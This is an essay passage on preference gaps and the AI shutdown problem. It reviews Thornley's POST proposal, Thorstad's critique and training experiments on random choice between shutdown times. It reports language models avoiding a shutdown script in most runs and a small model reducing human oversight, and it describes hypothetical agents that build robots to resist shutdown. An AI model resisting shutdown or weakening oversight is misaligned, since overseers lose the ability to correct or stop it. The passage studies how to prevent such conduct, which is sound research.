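At even odds, as at any credence in B above 1/6, the agent has a gap between stopping and going on. It may therefore go on, and half the time it will then get A−. If it also tosses a coin at node 1 to decide whether to go on, it gets A in half of all cases, B in a quarter and A− in a quarter. Over a hundred runs, it would get A− about 25 times, losing about 25 units of the first good compared with taking A in those runs and gaining nothing in return.

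A biased coin reduces the loss. If the coin selects B 99 times in a hundred, the agent will rarely get A−. But an agent free to set the odds could make the coin always select B, which is the same as planning to take B.

The agent can instead toss a coin at node 1 to choose between two whole plans, "stop" and "go on and take B". Neither plan leads to A−, so the agent never gets it if it follows the plan the coin selects. The same method works in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, where the agent can toss a coin to choose between "go up and take B" and "go down and take A". If it waited until the later node to toss a coin, it would have an even chance of getting a soured option whichever way it had gone.

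An agent that picks a plan by tossing a coin still needs a reason to keep to it. If the coin selects "go on and take B" but the agent tosses again at node 2, it has an even chance of A−. The first toss explains why the agent adopted this plan and not the other, but it gives the agent no more reason to keep to the plan than any other way of adopting it would.

An agent that tosses its coin at node 2 also has to obey it. If it tosses again whenever the coin comes up A−, the odds it relied on at node 1 were wrong. But this only changes the chances of two results that were already possible, whereas disobeying a coin tossed at node 1 allows the one result the procedure was meant to exclude.

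People may choose at random without using a coin. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses the people whom AI companies ask to say which of two answers from a language model is better. They have to pick one even if they can't compare the two. Someone who sees the same pair again later may pick the other answer. The paper proves that she will look irrational to a machine built to assume she can rank everything, even if she switched only because she couldn't compare the answers.

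### Predicted lotteries in the shutdown theorems

Elliott Thornley, who proposed the Caprice Rule, wants to build AI systems that choose at random between certain options, because he thinks this would stop them from resisting shutdown. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proved three theorems to show why this is hard. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

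*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out one of these theorems. Suppose the chance that the button gets pressed is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent anyone from pressing it, and 90% if the agent tries to press it. The agent compares the lottery it expects if the button stays unpressed with the lottery it expects if someone presses it, where a lottery is a set of possible results with their probabilities. If it prefers the unpressed lottery, it will reliably choose prevention, which raises its chance of getting that lottery from 50% to 90%. If it prefers the pressed lottery, it will reliably try to press the button.

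The proof uses six assumptions. Four are general conditions on preferences, such as transitivity and the principle that a higher chance of a preferred lottery is better. The fifth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows. The sixth is backward induction, applied here to lotteries. The agent works out what each act offers by predicting which lottery it would choose next.

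This last assumption requires a definite prediction, which an agent with a preference gap may lack. Suppose that pressing the button gives the agent A, and that if the button stays unpressed, the agent goes to node 2 and chooses between A− and B. If it predicts that it will take A−, it prefers the pressed lottery and will press the button itself. If it predicts that it will take B, it has a gap between the two lotteries and the theorem doesn't apply. Its preferences don't settle which prediction is right. The theorem is still true, but it covers only agents that have a definite prediction. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every gap can predict an even chance of A− and B. It has a gap between that lottery and A, so the theorem again gives it no reason to touch the button.

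Thorstad notes that some authors, including Binmore, reject backward induction, but he doesn't challenge it himself. He objects to the assumption that agents don't care whether they have interfered with the button. In the theorem's setting, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to, and an agent might likewise prefer to shut down on request. If people urgently want to switch the agent off, it should also treat that as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous.

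This is a good objection to using the theorem to show that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, which is how Thorstad thinks people use it. It is weaker against Thornley's engineering project, because Thornley wants a safeguard for agents that have turned out not to care enough about human wishes, and such agents wouldn't have the preferences Thorstad describes.

The experimental evidence that Thorstad reviews is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading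 models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of it.

Thornley also shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. This result assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, so it can lack a preference between early and late shutdown only if the two are exactly tied. Thornley therefore proposes giving agents preferential gaps, which let them lack a preference between two options that are not exactly tied.

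### A gap that no improvement closes

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a possible life of an artificial agent a trajectory, and the time before shutdown the trajectory's length. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. For example, if we fail to give an agent good goals, it might come to care only about paperclips. If it satisfies POST, it prefers five paperclips to four when shutdown comes at the same time in both cases. But it has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however many paperclips either contains. This lack of preference is permanent, unlike the one between A and B in the two-node example.

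Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This differs from the definition of a gap used so far. An agent that always takes B at node 2 purely from habit would count as preferring B on Thornley's definition, even if an improvement to A− had no effect on its ranking of the two. Thornley says he uses "preference" as a technical term and that only the agent's behaviour matters for safety.

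Thornley responds to the worry that an agent like this would decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that agents in the real world never choose between one definite length and another, but between lotteries in which every length has some probability. An agent that thought an act made a certain length impossible could never come to believe in that length after performing the act, whatever it observed, and Thornley considers this incompatible with competence. So resisting shutdown changes how likely each length is, but not which lengths are possible.

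Thornley then needs the principle that an agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries prefers not to give something up to shift probability from one to another. In his example, an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel, and a customer has no preference among the flavours on it. The server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley thinks the customer will refuse, whether her lack of preference is a tie or a gap.

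He applies it to an agent that wants paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown. Resisting costs it one paperclip:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized the expected number of paperclips would resist. But allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, and the only advantage of resisting is that it makes the longer life more likely. An agent that satisfies POST and the principle about paying will therefore allow shutdown. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. It prevents resistance only when resisting costs something, but he thinks it almost always does, because the agent could have spent the same time and energy on its goals. (He accepts that there are exceptions. The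 agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button.)

The argument here relies heavily on the principle about paying, which a preference gap doesn't guarantee. The agent in the two-node example violates it. Suppose it faces a fair coin toss between A and B. It can raise its chance of winning the first good to 90% by paying a tenth of a unit of whichever good it wins. At a weight of 0.6, paying scores about 5.7 and not paying scores 5. At a weight of 0.4, paying scores about 4.2 and not paying scores 5. The agent therefore has a preference gap between paying and not paying, and maximality permits it to pay.

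Thornley gives two further reasons to expect his principle to hold. First, he thinks it would be strange for someone to spin the wheel when she could have picked a flavour directly, and then pay to bias it on another day. Second, training should discourage such payments. If developers have left an agent choosing at random between two cups of coffee, the user probably doesn't mind which cup it brings, and would object if it spent money to influence the choice. The second reason suits his purposes better, because it requires only that developers can train some agents to refuse to pay, not that every agent with gaps will refuse.

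### An agent that foresees its own compliance

Thornley adds further conditions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence, and derives a stronger property. The agent adds up each option's expected utility for every possible length, ignoring how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the highest total. It behaves like someone who is certain that she cannot affect when she will die.

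An agent with this property can rank any two lotteries that involve the same lengths, and Thornley argues that it will face only such choices once deployed. If so, its preferences are complete over the options it has to choose between. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, when developers offer it choices between different lengths. After training, they affect its behaviour only by making it ignore the probabilities of the lengths. If the proposal works as intended, the agent would seldom reach a node where its preferences left its choice open, so it could use backward induction.

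An agent can still want something different from what it predicts it will do. In an example that Thornley adapts from Nate Soares and colleagues, an agent that earns money for its user is about to get some news. If the news is bad, it will earn nothing more and will shut down late. If the news is good, it could earn another $3, but it will probably shut down before it can. The agent predicts that it won't resist shutdown after good news, because resisting costs something. Before the news arrives, though, it would like to build a robot that will resist on its behalf if the news is good. The robot would raise the agent's average earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, and leave its average earnings given early shutdown at $2.

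Thornley expects the cost of such precautions to deter the agent. If the robot costs $1, average earnings fall to $1 for early shutdown and $2.33 for late shutdown, and the agent doesn't build it. Safety then depends partly on how much the agent must spend to bind itself, and the people in charge of the agent would have to control that amount.

Thornley also considers whether agents with gaps in their preferences would fill those gaps to avoid results like A−. He thinks they wouldn't need to, since they can make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson and others call this irrational, but Thornley replies that an engineer needs to know only that an agent can stick to its plan. He sets aside the question of whether the agent has a reason to take B at node 2. Developers would have to train the agent to keep to its plans, though, because an agent trained only to choose at random wherever it lacks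 a preference would end up with A− a quarter of the time in the two-node example.

### Rewarding random choice

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way of training agents to satisfy POST and tried it on simple agents. Two 2026 papers from the same project extended this work. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks to move around small grids and also trained a language model. A later version posted in June, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports tests on two larger language models.

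In the grids, an agent collects coins of different values until it shuts down. Each grid contains a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4. An agent trained with an ordinary reward for coins learns to press the button every time.

The new reward depends on what the agent did in earlier rounds. The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, a coin of value c earns

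λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest total the agent could have collected at that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and was 0.9 in the grid experiments.

The fraction c/m removes the advantage of a longer life, since collecting the coin worth 2 in a short round and the coin worth 4 in a long round both give 1. The other factor penalizes repetition. In the second of two rounds, it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first length and about 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always chose the same length would earn about 1.95 over the two rounds. The agent doesn't know what it did before, so it can't alternate deliberately, but if it chooses each length half the time, it earns slightly over 2 on average. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that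 maximizes this reward over two or more rounds chooses evenly between the available lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

The researchers measure neutrality and usefulness separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, a standard measure of randomness. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

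Cullen and colleagues used 976 grids for training and 200 for testing, counting rotated and reflected versions. No test grid was a variant of a training grid. They trained the networks with two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared them with networks that had received the ordinary reward. The language models in the June version, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned from 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a better and a worse option at each of two lengths. Five hundred test problems came from different kinds of task. The scores on the test sets were:

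| Agent | Neutrality without the new reward | Neutrality with it | Usefulness without it | Usefulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The language models learned to choose almost exactly evenly, but the agents in the grids were less balanced. A score of 0.75 in a single grid would mean choosing one length about 79% of the time. The researchers were surprised that these agents collected a larger share of the available coins in new grids than the agents with the ordinary reward. They suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

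Thornley wants agents to choose at random between lengths only so that they won't give up anything to influence their shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents* tests for this with 500 problems in which a model can make a longer life more likely. Doing so always raises its expected score but lowers its score at each length, as resisting does in the paperclip example. The training problems contained no probabilities, so this kind of choice was new to the models.

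After training, Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of problems on which influencing shutdown was the more likely choice fell from more than half for each model to under 1% for Qwen and zero for Llama. Both averages ended well below one half, so the models hadn't simply become more random. But a model that acted on these probabilities would still give something up to influence shutdown in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, whereas an agent with Thornley's Neutrality would never do so.

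The control tests suggest that the two models learned somewhat different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at each length, chose about evenly when it made no difference, and leaned against it when it lowered the score. Thornley's theory predicts this pattern. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at each length, so it may have partly learned to avoid such options in general.

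In an earlier experiment, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the chance to influence a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. A version with the ordinary reward did so in 91% of 100 test problems, compared with 47% for the version with the new reward. A model that had only learned to pick at random between the two options would have done so about half the time. The June tests are better evidence because they can distinguish random picking from the intended behavior.

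### What the randomness costs

Thorstad argues that this training makes agents much less useful than their scores suggest. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while one that presses it half the time collects 3 on average. Both have a perfect usefulness score, because each collects everything available at the length it chooses. If the second coin were worth 100, the agents would average 100 and 51, and both scores would still be perfect. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

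Thornley expects the loss to be smaller outside training, where agents choose between lotteries. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 later, with a 1% chance of shutting down in between. Its earnings under early and late shutdown add up to 1 + 1 = 2 if it takes the money now and 0 + 3 = 3 if it invests, so it invests. The June version leaves the experimental test of this claim to future work.

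Thornley concedes that these agents will be reckless in other cases. One of his agents can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely instead of 1%, and the agent will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. It steals because that gets it a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, even though it would average $100 by working legally and only $3 by stealing.

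Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you are better off if you kept the money, but keeping it makes jail more likely. Thornley replies to a similar comparison that the argument fails for people because they prefer paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. The agent has no corresponding preference between a longer life and a shorter one. This reply shows that the agent is consistent, but its user would rather have the $100. Thornley also answers that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown can be retrained to dislike stealing, so developers get more than one attempt.

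Benavoli and colleagues propose a different solution to the shutdown problem. Their agent's preference about shutdown depends on what the human says, and her instruction takes priority over its other tasks, so that no gain on a task could outweigh an order to shut down. This agent wouldn't need to choose at random between lengths, and its response to the order would be easy to predict. But developers would have to give it the right attitude to human instructions. Thornley designed his proposal for cases where they fail to do this, and he thinks random choice between lengths is easier to teach because it is simpler and easier to reward accurately.

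### Whether random choice reveals a gap or a prediction

Thornley recognizes that random choice alone doesn't establish a preference gap, because an agent might also choose at random between options it likes equally. Again, we can tell the two cases apart by improving one option slightly.

The experiments do something close to this by varying the value of the coins from grid to grid, and the trained agents still choose each length some of the time. The language models also choose the better of two options of the same length. On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent that reliably does all this has a preference gap.

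The reward suggests another explanation, however. It divides the coins collected by the maximum available at that length, so the best short option and the best long option always earn the same reward. An agent that cared only about this fraction could rank all the options, with the two best ones tied. If someone then improved the best long option, the agent would measure it against a higher maximum and the tie would remain. This agent and one with a gap would make the same choices in the tests of POST, so those tests don't show which kind training has produced. This may not matter for Thornley's purposes, as long as the agent also refuses to give anything up to influence shutdown.

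There is even less evidence that the agents predict their own choices. A policy can choose each length half the time without containing an estimate of how often it will do so. The training didn't require one either. It rewarded the agents for varying their choices and kept them from remembering earlier ones.

The networks trained on grids learned something slightly similar. PPO and A2C use a second component, called a critic, that learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given position. That reward depends on the agent's later moves, so the estimate averages over them as if they were chance events. But the critic produces a single expected reward, not a probability for each later choice. Its estimates are used to train the agent, not to choose its moves.

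The two-node example suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train one copy of a model to take B at node 2 nine times out of ten and another to take it once in ten, without showing either copy node 1, and then give both the whole tree. If the copies predicted their own behaviour and used the prediction, the second would stop with A every time, because its chance of taking B is below 1/6. The first would have a gap between stopping and going on, and would sometimes go on.
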